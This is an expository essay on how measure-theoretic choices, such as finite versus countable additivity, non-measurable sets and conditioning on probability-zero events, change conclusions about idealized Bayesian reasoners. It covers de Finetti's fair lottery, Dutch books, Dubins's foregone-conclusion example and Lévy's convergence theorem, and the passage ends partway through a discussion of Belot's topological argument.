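# When measure-theoretic technicalities change substantive conclusions about idealized reasoners

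## Idealized reasoners and the measure theory they rest on

An idealized reasoner is an agent with exact probabilities, exact utilities and no limits on computation. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists use such agents as models of rational belief and choice, and they often summarize results about them in one line, such as "an open-minded Bayesian finds the truth" or "every zero-sum game has a value". These summaries are usually theorems about problems with finitely many possibilities and options. Infinite problems involve measure theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with length, volume and probability. Its rules determine which sets have a probability and how the probabilities of infinitely many events add up. In some problems, these rules also determine what an ideal agent believes, what it does and how much it can guarantee, although most users of the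 theory treat them as routine details.

### The agent

The usual model comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Liu (2020) describes it in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*. The model has a set of states, exactly one of which is the true state of the world. An event is a set of states, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has a probability function $P$ on events and a utility function $u$ on consequences, and prefers the act $f$ with the highest expected utility, which for finitely many states is $\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$.

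When the agent learns that an event $E$ has happened, it conditions on $E$: its new probability for any event $A$ is the conditional probability

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

For example, three tosses of a fair coin give eight states, each with probability 1/8, and 256 events. An agent that values money linearly will pay up to 1 dollar for a ticket that returns 8 dollars on three heads. Once the first toss has landed heads, the ticket is worth 2 dollars to the agent.

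No human being reasons quite like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the main complaints: the agent's credences (its degrees of belief) are precise to infinitely many digits and perfectly coherent, and it gives credence 1 to every logical truth. But with eight states the model is at least fully specified, since the agent can give a number to each of the 256 events. With infinitely many states, the modeller first has to decide which sets of states count as events.

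### Tossing for ever

Suppose the tossing never stops, so a state is now an infinite sequence of heads and tails. A finite record shows only how the sequence begins. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, use the term *cylinder* for the set of all sequences that begin with a given finite string. The fair-coin measure gives the cylinder for a string of $n$ tosses the probability of that string, $2^{-n}$.

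Finite unions of cylinders are the events that some fixed number of tosses will settle. No fixed number of tosses will settle whether tails ever stops turning up, or whether the proportion of heads approaches one half. To include such events, mathematicians use a sigma-algebra, a family of events that contains the complement of each member and the union of any infinite sequence of members. The smallest sigma-algebra that contains all the cylinders is the family of Borel sets. Its members are the events that can be reached from cylinders by countably many unions, intersections and complements.

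Probabilities on this larger family can obey either of two addition rules. Finite additivity requires $P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ exclude each other. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{n=1}^{\infty} A_n\Big) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} P(A_n).$$

A function that obeys the finite rule but not the countable one is *merely finitely additive*.

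The gap between the two rules can be wide. Suppose we divide the tosses into blocks, with the first two tosses in one block, the next three in another, the next four in another, and so on. Let $U$ be the event that at least one block comes up all heads. The blocks have chances 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of doing so, and under countable additivity the probability of $U$ is about 0.42. Finite additivity gives only the lower bound, because it requires $U$ to be at least as probable as an all-heads block among the first $k$, for every $k$. It sets no upper bound below 1, because no finite record of tosses rules out $U$. An agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive can therefore give $U$ any probability from 0.42 to 1 and still agree with the fair-coin measure about every bet that finitely many tosses settle. For a ticket that pays 100 dollars if $U$ happens, one such agent might pay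 at most 42 dollars and another as much as 95.

The standard axioms on preference do not imply that the second agent is irrational. The main theorem of *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), like Savage's, yields only a finitely additive function. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes Savage's remark that he knew "of no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity". It also quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms made countable additivity standard, as saying that "it is almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning".

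Adding an axiom can rule out the 95-dollar bid. Liu considers a condition that Villegas proposed in 1964, that if each event in a growing sequence is no more probable than $B$, then neither is the union of the whole sequence. Let $B$ be the event that the first four tosses give one of seven chosen outcomes out of the sixteen, which has probability 0.4375. An all-heads block among the first $k$ is less probable than $B$ for every $k$, so $U$ cannot be more probable than $B$. The condition is attractive, but it is close to countable additivity stated in terms of preference, so someone who doubts countable additivity has little reason to accept it.

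Whether an event happens *almost surely* depends on the probability function, because the phrase means that the event's complement has probability zero according to that function. Under the fair-coin measure, heads almost surely turns up at some point, although the sequence of endless tails is one of the states. But an agent that gives probability 1/2 to the coin's being fair and 1/2 to its having two tails gives endless tails probability 1/2, and after ten tails in a row its credence in the two-tailed coin is 1024/1025. Khan and his co-authors define almost-sure convergence to the truth by the agent's own probability function. The agent gives probability 1 to the set of sequences along which its credence in a hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

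### Choices that finite problems never raise

Countable additivity conflicts with some familiar assumptions about fairness. For example, it rules out a uniform probability distribution over infinitely many tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities must add up to 1, but if they are all equal, they add up to infinity when positive and to zero when zero. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti took this as a reason to keep the uniform distribution and give up countable additivity.

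The same arithmetic shows that some sets have no probability. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali proved that some sets of real numbers have no length. His proof, as Holroyd and Soo recount in *A Non-Measurable Set from Coin-Flips* (2006), puts two numbers in the same group whenever their difference is rational, then picks one number from each group. In *How to make an infinite fair lottery* (2014), Pruss runs the argument directly on coin tosses. Two sequences belong to the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, and $A_0$ is a set containing one sequence picked from each group. Reversing the tosses at a given finite set of positions in every member of $A_0$ yields a new set. There are only countably many finite sets of positions, so this produces a list $A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$ Every sequence belongs to exactly one set on the list, because it differs from the pick in its group at exactly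 one finite set of positions. Reversing finitely many tosses of a fair coin doesn't change probabilities, so all the sets on the list must be equally probable. But then their probabilities sum to zero or infinity, when they should sum to 1. $A_0$ is therefore non-measurable, and the fair-coin measure cannot be extended to it while keeping both countable additivity and the symmetry of the coin.

The step "pick one sequence from each group" needs a closer look, because there are uncountably many groups and nobody has a rule that singles out a member of each. Under the axiom of choice, which Ernst Zermelo formulated in 1904 and mathematicians normally assume, a set of such picks exists anyway. As Liu reports, Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that without the full axiom one can consistently hold that every set of real numbers has a length, provided that a certain assumption about very large infinite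 numbers is itself consistent. Norton concludes in *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine* that people can infer that non-measurable sets exist but have no instructions for constructing one.

A modeller has to give something up, and most restrict the agent's probabilities to Borel sets or a similar family, leaving $A_0$ out. Savage wanted a probability for every set of states, so he gave up countable additivity instead. Blackwell and Diaconis (1996), in *A Non-Measurable Tail Set*, see an advantage in requiring only finite additivity, since a finitely additive function on a smaller family always extends to all sets. They also see a serious drawback, because the extensions depend on the axiom of choice, which in their view "renders the whole subject unreal". Giving up countable additivity also does not always preserve symmetry. According to Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity Versus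 Countable Additivity*, finitely additive length and area can be defined for every bounded set on the line and in the plane so that they do not change when a set is moved or rotated. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1914 that no such volume exists in three dimensions.

Assigning a probability to a non-measurable set can also prevent an agent from learning whether the set contains the true sequence. Pruss (2017), in *A simple "construction" of non-measurable sets from coin-toss sequences*, simplifies an example from Blackwell and Diaconis. Using the axiom of choice, he obtains a set $N$ that contains exactly one of each sequence and its mirror image (the sequence with heads and tails swapped). Changing finitely many tosses never moves a sequence into or out of $N$. By symmetry, $N$ should have probability 1/2. But an agent that accepts this will still assign $N$ probability 1/2 after any finite number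 of tosses, whether or not the true sequence is in $N$. The convergence theorems rule this out for a countably additive agent, so $N$ cannot be one of the events to which it assigns probabilities.

Even when every relevant event has a probability, that probability may be zero. Any infinite sequence of tosses lies inside a cylinder of probability $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, so its probability is zero, but some sequence will occur. Some philosophers have hoped to reserve probability zero for impossible events by allowing infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that this fails. The argument compares heads on every toss with heads on every toss from the second onwards. If these are events of the same kind, they have the same probability $p$. But the first event requires one more head, so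 $p = p/2$, and $p$ is zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, replies that the two events are not alike in the sense the argument needs. Whichever of them is right, each infinite sequence has probability zero in the standard theory, where probabilities are real numbers.

Events with probability zero matter because conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence. If an agent spreads its credence evenly over a coin's possible biases, from 0 to 1, the hypothesis that the bias is exactly 1/2 has probability zero, so the formula for conditional probability yields 0/0. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent's credence in heads, given that the coin is fair, should plainly be 1/2. One repair treats conditional probabilities as basic, and another uses infinitesimals. Kolmogorov's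 approach approximates the hypothesis by a shrinking series of events with positive probability and takes the limit.

The limit can depend on the series. Suppose that an agent has two coins, with independent and uniformly distributed biases $X$ and $Y$, and learns that the biases are equal. Its credence that the common bias exceeds 1/2 should be 1/2 if it approximates "equal" by a small *difference* between $X$ and $Y$, but 3/4 if it uses a *ratio* close to 1, because a given ratio allows a larger difference between large biases than between small ones. The agent's unconditional probabilities are the same in both calculations.

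### Games

Several of the disputed one-line claims concern players rather than solitary agents, and they need a little vocabulary.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's moves, from which the player draws a move at random. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Tossing the coin to decide which side to show is a mixed strategy.

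A *zero-sum game* is a two-player game in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Matching pennies is an example, because one player wins the dollar that the other loses.

An *equilibrium* is a strategy for each player such that no player would do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives each an average payoff of zero.

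When a player has infinitely many moves, a mixed strategy is a probability function on an infinite set. The choice between finite and countable additivity then affects which strategies the player has.

### What makes a difference substantive

A measure-theoretic condition is substantive if changing it affects the agent's beliefs, choices, or guarantees, or whether an opponent can exploit it. A change that only requires a different proof of the same conclusion does not count. The ticket on $U$ meets this criterion because two agents that agree about every finite run of tosses bid different amounts for it.

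Khan and his colleagues give an example of each sort in their re-examination of a 2021 paper by Michael Nielsen on learning without countable additivity. According to one of Nielsen's theorems, uncountably many merely finitely additive functions lead to an especially strong form of convergence to the truth. His proof relied on extensions that do not exist, but Khan and colleagues found another proof, so the conclusion about the agents stands. According to Nielsen's main theorem, two conditions are sufficient for that strong convergence. Khan and colleagues constructed an agent that meets both conditions but does not converge in the strong sense, so the conditions do not guarantee it.

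The claims at issue are *finite-case summaries*: one-line statements about ideal agents that are theorems for finite problems and that people repeat without their conditions. They are:

- An ideal agent can treat any collection of alternatives as equally likely.
- A Bayesian comes to believe the truth as evidence accumulates.
- A prior that rules nothing out will find the truth.
- An ideal agent has a probability for every event.
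- Every undominated policy is Bayesian. (A policy is undominated when no other does at least as well in every state and better in some.)
- Every zero-sum game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee to get and the other can guarantee not to exceed.
- Every game in which players hold private information has an equilibrium.
- Bayesian players who meet again and again learn to play an equilibrium.
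- Nobody can reliably guess a number on which their evidence has no bearing.
- A coherent reasoner can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

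## A fair lottery on the whole numbers

An ideal agent can treat finitely many alternatives as equally likely. If its credences obey the probability axioms, it also never has a reason to avoid free information, and nobody can trap it in a Dutch book, a set of bets that it finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. With infinitely many alternatives, an agent may not have all three advantages together. The standard example is the lottery for which de Finetti gave up countable additivity, with one equally likely ticket for each whole number. An agent that believes this lottery is fair can satisfy every axiom of finitely additive probability and still lose money to an opponent who takes no risk.

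### De Finetti's case for the lottery

De Finetti held that probabilities are an individual's degrees of belief. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini 2012) traces the correspondence with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet that resulted from de Finetti's first paper against countable additivity. The lottery was his main example. Under countable additivity, the tickets' chances must add up to 1, so some finite batch of tickets must have 99 percent of the probability. An agent with no information about the draw would have to be nearly certain that the winner is in that batch. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) quotes de Finetti, who thought it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral", should force such a bias on anyone.

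A finitely additive probability function can give every ticket the same probability, 0. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, builds such a function by starting with a fair lottery on the numbers from 1 to $n$ and letting $n$ grow. The chance of an even number tends to 1/2, that of a multiple of 7 to 1/7, and that of a power of 2 to 0. For some sets the proportion does not converge, but a theorem guarantees that one can choose among the possible limits consistently. Every function built this way gives each finite set of tickets probability 0, so the agent is certain that the winning number is greater than any given number, such as a trillion.

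Liu compares 1729 with $2^{77{,}232{,}917}-1$, which was the largest known prime at the time and would fill about 6,685 sheets of A4 paper. It is hard to imagine a process that would give these two numbers the same chance of being picked. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had earlier objected that any real process would favour smaller numbers. These are good reasons not to believe in a fair lottery. But de Finetti needed only the weaker claim that such a belief is permissible, and doubts about real processes do not show that it is incoherent.

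### Selling every ticket

A more direct objection comes from de Finetti's own test of coherence, the Dutch book. For the agent, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if number $n$ wins is worth nothing, whatever $n$ is, but a ticket that pays 1 dollar whichever number wins is worth 1 dollar. An opponent can therefore get a ticket on every number from the agent for free and sell the agent a ticket on the whole lottery for 1 dollar. When a number comes up, the agent receives 1 dollar on its own ticket and pays 1 dollar on the opponent's winning ticket, so it loses the dollar it spent at the start.

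The agent is still certain to lose money if the opponent pays a small amount for each ticket, as Easwaran shows in *Why Countable Additivity?*, following an idea of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. This answers the objection that no sensible agent gives tickets away, since a free ticket can only cost the giver money. Suppose the opponent pays 1/3 of a dollar for ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3, and so on. The agent considers every price strictly better than fair, but the payments total only 50 cents, and the agent owes a dollar on the winning ticket.

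These small payments also answer the worry that the argument would make the fair-coin measure incoherent, which nobody wants to accept. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has uncountably many possible outcomes, each with probability 0. An opponent who tried the same strategy there would have to pay a positive amount for each of uncountably many tickets, and those amounts add up to infinity. Easwaran concludes that bets at strictly favourable prices support additivity only for countable collections.

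De Finetti knew about the argument from the countable book and rejected it. A Dutch book argument assumes that an agent that finds each bet acceptable must accept them all together. He thought this a fair approximation for a few small bets, and Howson points out that the argument for the finite axioms needs at most three at a time. For infinitely many bets, the assumption amounts to what de Finetti's critics are trying to prove. An agent that believes in the fair lottery can see that the whole book is worth minus 1 dollar and would turn it down if offered it as a single package. De Finetti therefore called credences coherent when no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss, and the fair lottery passes that test.

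An example by the philosopher Vann McGee from 1999 gives his suspicion some support, because it is an infinite book against an agent whose credences are countably additive. The bets concern a fair coin:

- The first bet loses 1 dollar on heads and wins 3 on tails.
- The second loses 4 dollars if the first toss is tails, and wins 12 if tails first appears on the second toss.
- The third loses 12 dollars if tails first appears on the second toss, and wins 32 if it first appears on the third.

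The series continues in the same way, and each bet has an expected gain of 1 dollar. But the agent always loses any winnings on the next bet and ends up exactly 1 dollar down however the coin lands. Richard Pettigrew concluded in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) that losing to an infinite book is not a sign of irrationality.

That conclusion treats the two books as equals, but the stakes in McGee's book grow without limit, while the agent's running total in the lottery book never falls more than a dollar below zero. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, points to a theorem in unpublished lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman. If infinite books are allowed only when the running totals stay within some fixed bound, then a Dutch book exists against an agent exactly when the agent violates countable additivity.

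Lopez-Wild prefers to state the condition in terms of expected value, and admits an infinite book only if its value is the limit of the values of its finite parts. This excludes McGee's book, whose first $n$ bets are worth $n$ dollars. It also excludes the simple lottery book if we use the expectations of the agent being tested, who values giving away the first $n$ tickets at 0 for every $n$, and giving away all of them at minus 1. Freedman's limit on the stakes avoids this difficulty, but de Finetti can still say that the agent should judge an infinite package as a whole. An argument that needed only a few bets would be stronger.

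### A hypothesis that every draw confirms

The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that makes this possible. Let $H$ be a hypothesis with prior probability 1/2. If $H$ is true, a machine draws the number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. If $H$ is false, the machine runs the fair lottery. The agent's probability of seeing a given number, and its credence in $H$ afterwards, are

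$$P(n)=\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}+\tfrac12\cdot 0=2^{-(n+1)},\qquad P(H\mid n)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}{2^{-(n+1)}}=1.$$

Every number has positive probability, so nothing goes wrong with the division. Whatever number appears, the agent becomes certain of $H$. It can work this out before the draw, while its credence in $H$ is still 1/2. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 paper of that name. (If the fair lottery had a last ticket, however far away, a large enough number would count against $H$ and the effect would disappear.)

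Vaguer evidence can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent hears only that the number is greater than 10. This evidence has probability 1/1024 if $H$ is true and probability 1 if $H$ is false, so the agent's credence in $H$ falls to 1/1025. If it then hears that the number is 14, or any other number above 10, its credence rises to 1.

An opponent can now make money from two trades. Before the draw, the opponent offers the agent 51 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if $H$ is true. The agent thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents, so it sells. After the draw, it thinks the ticket is worth a full dollar, so it buys the ticket back for 99 cents. It has lost 48 cents whether $H$ is true or false. De Finetti's complaint about infinite collections of bets does not apply in the same way, because only two transactions take place, though the list of numbers that the machine might draw is still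 infinite.

An agent that foresees this can refuse the first trade, but it then has a reason to avoid learning the number. Suppose it must choose between 30 dollars for certain and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if $H$ is false. If it chooses now, it takes the ticket, which it values at 50 dollars. If it looks at the number first, it will be certain of $H$ and take the 30 dollars. It knows this in advance, so it would pay almost 20 dollars to avoid looking.

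In finite problems this cannot happen. The usual proof, often credited to the statistician I. J. Good, compares looking before choosing with choosing at once:

$$\sum_n P(n)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid n]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_n P(n)\,E[u(a)\mid n]\;=\;\max_a E[u(a)].$$

The left side is the value of looking at $n$ and then choosing the best act $a$. It is at least as large as the middle expression, because an agent that picks the best act for each $n$ does no worse than one that sticks to a single act. The final equality requires an act's overall value to be the average of its values given each $n$, which fails for the lottery. Given any number, the ticket against $H$ is worth 0, so its average is 0, but the agent values it at 50 dollars before the draw.

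De Finetti accepted the example and said that such results are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also suggested betting by fixing a cutoff in advance, then backing $H$ if the number is at or below it and the fair lottery if the number is above it. This is good advice by the agent's own prior. Suppose that, in the choice just described, the agent plans to take the 30 dollars if the number is at most 10 and the ticket otherwise. If $H$ is false, the number exceeds 10 with probability 1 and the agent gets 100 dollars. If $H$ is true, it almost always gets 30. The plan is worth about 64.99 dollars, which is much better than not looking. Raising the cutoff always improves the plan a little, so there is no best cutoff.

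The agent will not want to carry out the plan. If the number is 14, the plan requires it to take the ticket against $H$, but by then it is certain that $H$ is true. An agent that can bind itself in advance would pay to see the number, whereas one that acts on its updated credences would pay not to see it. Howson objects that de Finetti's betting rule merely hides the conflict between the prior of 1/2 and the conditional probabilities of 1. I. J. Good's result assumes that the agent acts on its new credences after it looks, so the betting rule also does not rescue the claim that such an agent welcomes free information.

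### Conglomerability

The property that fails in Dubins's example has a name, conglomerability. Let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be a partition, which means that exactly one of these events will happen. A probability function $P$ is conglomerable in the partition if, for every event $D$ and all numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$,

$$k_1\le P(D\mid E_i)\le k_2\ \text{ for every } i\quad\text{implies}\quad k_1\le P(D)\le k_2.$$

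In the example, $P(H\mid n)$ is 1 for every $n$, so $P(H)$ would have to be 1 as well, but it is 1/2.

Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability in every countable partition, because it makes $P(D)$ a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. In Dubins's example the weights $P(n)$ add up to only 1/2. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that this kind of failure extends beyond the lottery. As Howson reports, under fairly general conditions every merely finitely additive function that takes infinitely many values fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition.

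Every such failure exposes the agent to both problems. Suppose that $P(D)=p$, but that $P(D\mid E_i)$ is at least $q$ for every $i$, where $q>p$. A ticket that pays 1 dollar if $D$ is false is worth $1-p$ to the agent before it learns which $E_i$ is true, and at most $1-q$ afterwards. Offered a choice between the ticket and any sum of money between those two values, the agent prefers the ticket now and will prefer the money later, whatever it learns. An opponent can charge it for swapping in each direction, and if the agent can choose only once, it will pay to choose before the evidence arrives.

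Countable additivity does not guarantee conglomerability in every partition. The 1984 paper also shows that a probability function that admits uncountable partitions fails to be conglomerable in at least one of them. Most cells in those partitions have probability zero, so the conditional probabilities depend on how one takes a limit, as they did for the two coins with equal biases. This weakens any argument that conglomerability is always a requirement of reason. But in Dubins's example, the agent gives positive probability to each whole number it might learn, so the result does not depend on a choice of limit.

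### Trying to keep the lottery, or to forbid it

Some philosophers have tried to keep the tickets equal without giving them probability 0. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) generalizes the Dutch book framework so that an agent can hold the tickets equally likely without pricing each at zero. Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten give each ticket the same infinitesimal chance. But infinitesimals do not remove the foregone conclusion, as Alexander Pruss objected in 2012. If each ticket in the fair lottery has infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$, the agent's credence in $H$ after seeing $n$ is $2^{-n}/(2^{-n}+\varepsilon)$, which differs from 1 by only an infinitesimal.

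In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), Howson defended de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity. He denied that Dubins's example was a real paradox and took it as an argument against conditioning. In his posthumous 2024 paper, he called giving up conditioning "a strategy of despair", because it comes close to giving up Bayesianism. He now blamed the lottery, and proposed to exclude it with the rule that if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, then so does the proposition that they are all true.

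The rule is motivated by the idea that an agent should be certain of whatever follows from premises it is certain of. In ordinary first-order logic, whatever follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them, so finite additivity is enough. It is not enough for infinite conjunctions, which probability theory regularly uses. In Dubins's example, the new rule requires the agent to be certain of $H$ from the start. For every $n$, the agent is certain of "if the number is $n$, then $H$", and because some number must come up, these conditionals together imply $H$. The rule also forbids the fair lottery, because the agent is certain of each ticket that it will lose and also certain that one will win.

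Howson considered this rule much weaker than countable additivity and left open whether to adopt the stronger axiom. The difference matters because his rule does not prevent all exploitation. Stinchcombe describes a milder version of the example, also due to Dubins, which Seidenfeld and Schervish turned into a money pump in 1983. Let $G$ have prior probability 1/2. If $G$ is false, number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. If $G$ is true, the distribution is an equal mixture of that one and the fair lottery, so $n$ has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The agent's credence in $G$ then drops from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever number it sees.

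Suppose this agent holds a gamble that yields 60 units of utility if $G$ is false and nothing if it is true, and can exchange it for a certain 35 units. The gamble is worth 30 units before the draw and 40 afterwards. The agent will therefore give up a little utility to exchange the gamble for the sure amount, and after any draw it will give up a little more to change back. Howson's rule permits all of this because every combination of a number with the truth or falsity of $G$ has positive probability, so the agent has no certainties for the rule to apply to beyond what is true in every state.

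### Savage's framework and the missing probability

Savage preferred to treat countable additivity "as a special hypothesis in certain contexts" and left it out of his postulates. Requiring only finite additivity does allow more priors, which helps with the theorem that links undominated policies to Bayesian ones, and more mixed strategies in games. Liu finds Savage's own mathematical reasons for leaving out countable additivity inconclusive. One of them was that a uniform distribution on the whole numbers cannot be countably additive. But Savage conceded that a postulate requiring partitions into equally probable events could fairly be called "flagrantly ad hoc", so losing one uniform distribution should not have troubled him much.

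Under common set-theoretic assumptions, such as the continuum hypothesis, Savage's framework rules out countable additivity. Stinchcombe points out that Savage needs a state space that the agent can divide into events of arbitrarily small probability, and that he gives a probability to every set of states. Under these assumptions, no countably additive function meets both requirements. Savage's agents are therefore only finitely additive, and they can be indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. For example, suppose an agent that believes in the fair lottery is offered a prize of $1/n$ dollars if number $n$ wins. Every outcome pays something, but for any positive amount, the agent is certain that the prize will be smaller, so it will pay nothing for the offer.

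Stinchcombe proposes repairing the framework by adding states. In Dubins's first example, the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 1/2. Stinchcombe proves that one can enlarge the state space and extend the agent's probability function to a countably additive one that gives the missing half to the new states. Each original event corresponds to an event of the same probability in the larger space, and the agent ranks the original acts as before, provided that its utility function is continuous and its acts meet a mild condition. Adding a single point called "infinity" would not be enough, because the fair lottery gives probability 1/2 to the even numbers and 1/7 to the multiples of 7, and the new states have to preserve these distinctions.

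On this reading, the foregone conclusion disappears. The agent gives probability 1/2 to seeing an ordinary number, which makes $H$ true, and probability 1/2 to ending up in one of the new states, which makes $H$ false. Its prior of 1/2 for $H$ is therefore the average of its possible posteriors, 1 and 0. Looking before choosing is valuable again, because the agent can take the 30 dollars if it sees an ordinary number and the 100-dollar ticket if it does not, which is worth 65 dollars on average. The value of de Finetti's cutoff plans approaches this amount as the cutoff rises, because a very high cutoff separates the ordinary numbers from the new states almost perfectly.

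The repair creates a larger space containing sets to which the agent can assign no probability, which Savage had wanted to avoid. Even the smallest suitable space is enormous and lacks many of the number line's convenient features. De Finetti objected more fundamentally that mathematicians who add points in this way invent "new fictitious entities" to make the sums come out right. Stinchcombe answers that the added states are better described as initially unobserved, and that an economist should not build models of markets out of agents that anyone can pump for money. He also concedes that the money pumps rely on infinite constructions, which a follower of de Finetti could call just as fictitious.

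Whether the new states are fictitious seems to depend on the machine. If it might run forever without announcing a number, the new states stand for something that could happen, and an agent that gives them probability 1/2 has made no mistake. It sells its ticket on $H$ for 51 cents, and half the time no number appears, so the opponent never makes the second trade. But if the agent knows that the machine always announces a whole number, it loses 48 cents on every run. Stinchcombe's larger space explains the loss, since the agent bets as if half its credence were on outcomes it knows to be impossible, but the bets are still unwise.

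## What convergence with probability one leaves out

Countable additivity rules out the foregone conclusions of the fair lottery. It also supports the best-known argument that Bayesian learning works, which people usually shorten to "a Bayesian is certain to converge to the truth". This correctly describes what the agent believes, but it correctly predicts what will happen to the agent only under certain conditions. Agents who are equally certain that they will converge can have very different prospects of doing so.

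### Lévy's theorem

The French mathematician Paul Lévy published the underlying theorem in 1937. For endless coin tossing, let $A$ be any Borel set of sequences, let $\omega_n$ be the first $n$ tosses of the sequence $\omega$, and let $\mathbf 1_A(\omega)$ be 1 if $\omega$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is countably additive, then

$$P\big(\{\omega : P(A\mid \omega_n)\to \mathbf 1_A(\omega)\}\big)=1.$$

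The same function $P$ appears inside and outside the brackets, so it both produces the agent's credences and measures how likely they are to go wrong. As Zaffora Blando emphasizes in *Pride and Probability*, the theorem therefore establishes that a coherent agent cannot doubt its own reliability, but not, from the outside, that Bayesian learning is reliable.

Consider an agent that is sure a coin has a one-third chance of heads on each toss. It is certain that the long-run frequency of heads is 1/3, and it will still be certain after a million tosses of which two-thirds were heads, because every finite record is compatible with every long-run frequency. If the frequency really is 2/3, the agent never finds out. Lévy's theorem still holds, since the agent gives that outcome probability zero. (A related theorem by Joseph Doob, about the unknown chances behind the data, has the same limitation.)

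The proof uses countable additivity in three places, which matters when someone tries to do without it. Khan and colleagues set out the main steps. Fix a risk $\varepsilon$ and an accuracy $\delta$.

1. Find an event $C$ that some fixed number of tosses will settle and that almost coincides with $A$. Let $S$ be the event that exactly one of $A$ and $C$ happens. Countable additivity guarantees a $C$ for which $P(S)$ is below $\varepsilon\delta/2$.
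2. Look at the first toss, if any, at which the agent's credence in $S$ exceeds $\delta$. Given that this happens at toss $n$, the probability of $S$ is more than $\delta$. Adding over all $n$, which again takes countable additivity, shows that $P(S)$ is at least $\delta$ times the probability that it ever happens. That probability is therefore below $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Set aside $S$ and the event in step 2, which together have probability below $\varepsilon$. On the remaining sequences, $A$ is true exactly when $C$ is, so once the tosses have settled $C$, the credence in $A$ stays within $\delta$ of the truth.
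4. Repeat the argument for accuracies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with risks $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$, $\varepsilon/8$ and so on, and combine all the exceptional events into one. Countable additivity keeps its probability below $\varepsilon$.

This proves *almost-uniform* convergence, whereas almost-sure convergence alone guarantees only that the agent eventually reaches each accuracy with probability one. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a single event of probability below $\varepsilon$ outside which the agent reaches each accuracy by a deadline that does not depend on the sequence. An agent that accepts a 1 percent risk of failure can therefore draw up one timetable covering every accuracy it might want.

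### An agent that keeps changing its mind

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argued that this certainty is a defect. His examples concern hypotheses that no finite record can settle. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that from some point on, every toss lands tails. The following prior is of the kind he uses, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent gives half its credence to ordinary fair tossing, under which $R$ has probability zero. It gives the other half to a process that tosses a fair coin $k$ times and then produces tails for ever, where $k$ is 0, 1, 2 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its prior for $R$ is therefore 1/2. If the last head in the first $n$ tosses came at toss $m$ (with $m=0$ if there has been none), its odds on $R$ are

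$$\frac{P(R\mid\omega_n)}{1-P(R\mid\omega_n)}=\tfrac23\,2^{\,n-2m}+\tfrac13\,2^{-n}.$$

Once a head has appeared, the agent thinks $R$ more likely than not exactly when the current run of tails is longer than the entire sequence of tosses before it.

If $R$ is true, the odds roughly double with every further tail, and the credence tends to 1. If the coin is fair, the chance that a run of tails that long follows a head at toss $m$ is about $2^{-m}$. These chances have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many such runs occur and the credence tends to 0. The agent therefore gives probability 1 to ending up right about $R$, as Lévy's theorem requires.

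Now suppose that tosses 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on land heads, and all other tosses land tails. Then $R$ is false. But by toss 99, the agent gives a probability of less than one in $10^{23}$ to seeing another head. When toss 100 lands heads, the agent's credence in $R$ falls to about one in $10^{30}$. By toss 999 the agent is even more confident of $R$ than it was at toss 99, and its credence keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

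The agent gives probability zero to the set of all sequences that make it vacillate endlessly. Belot measures the set in another way, using topology, the study of closeness and limits:

- A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite record has a continuation that rules the set out. The sequences with tails on every even toss are an example, because one head on an even toss rules them all out.
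- A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Every countable set of sequences is meagre, including $R$.
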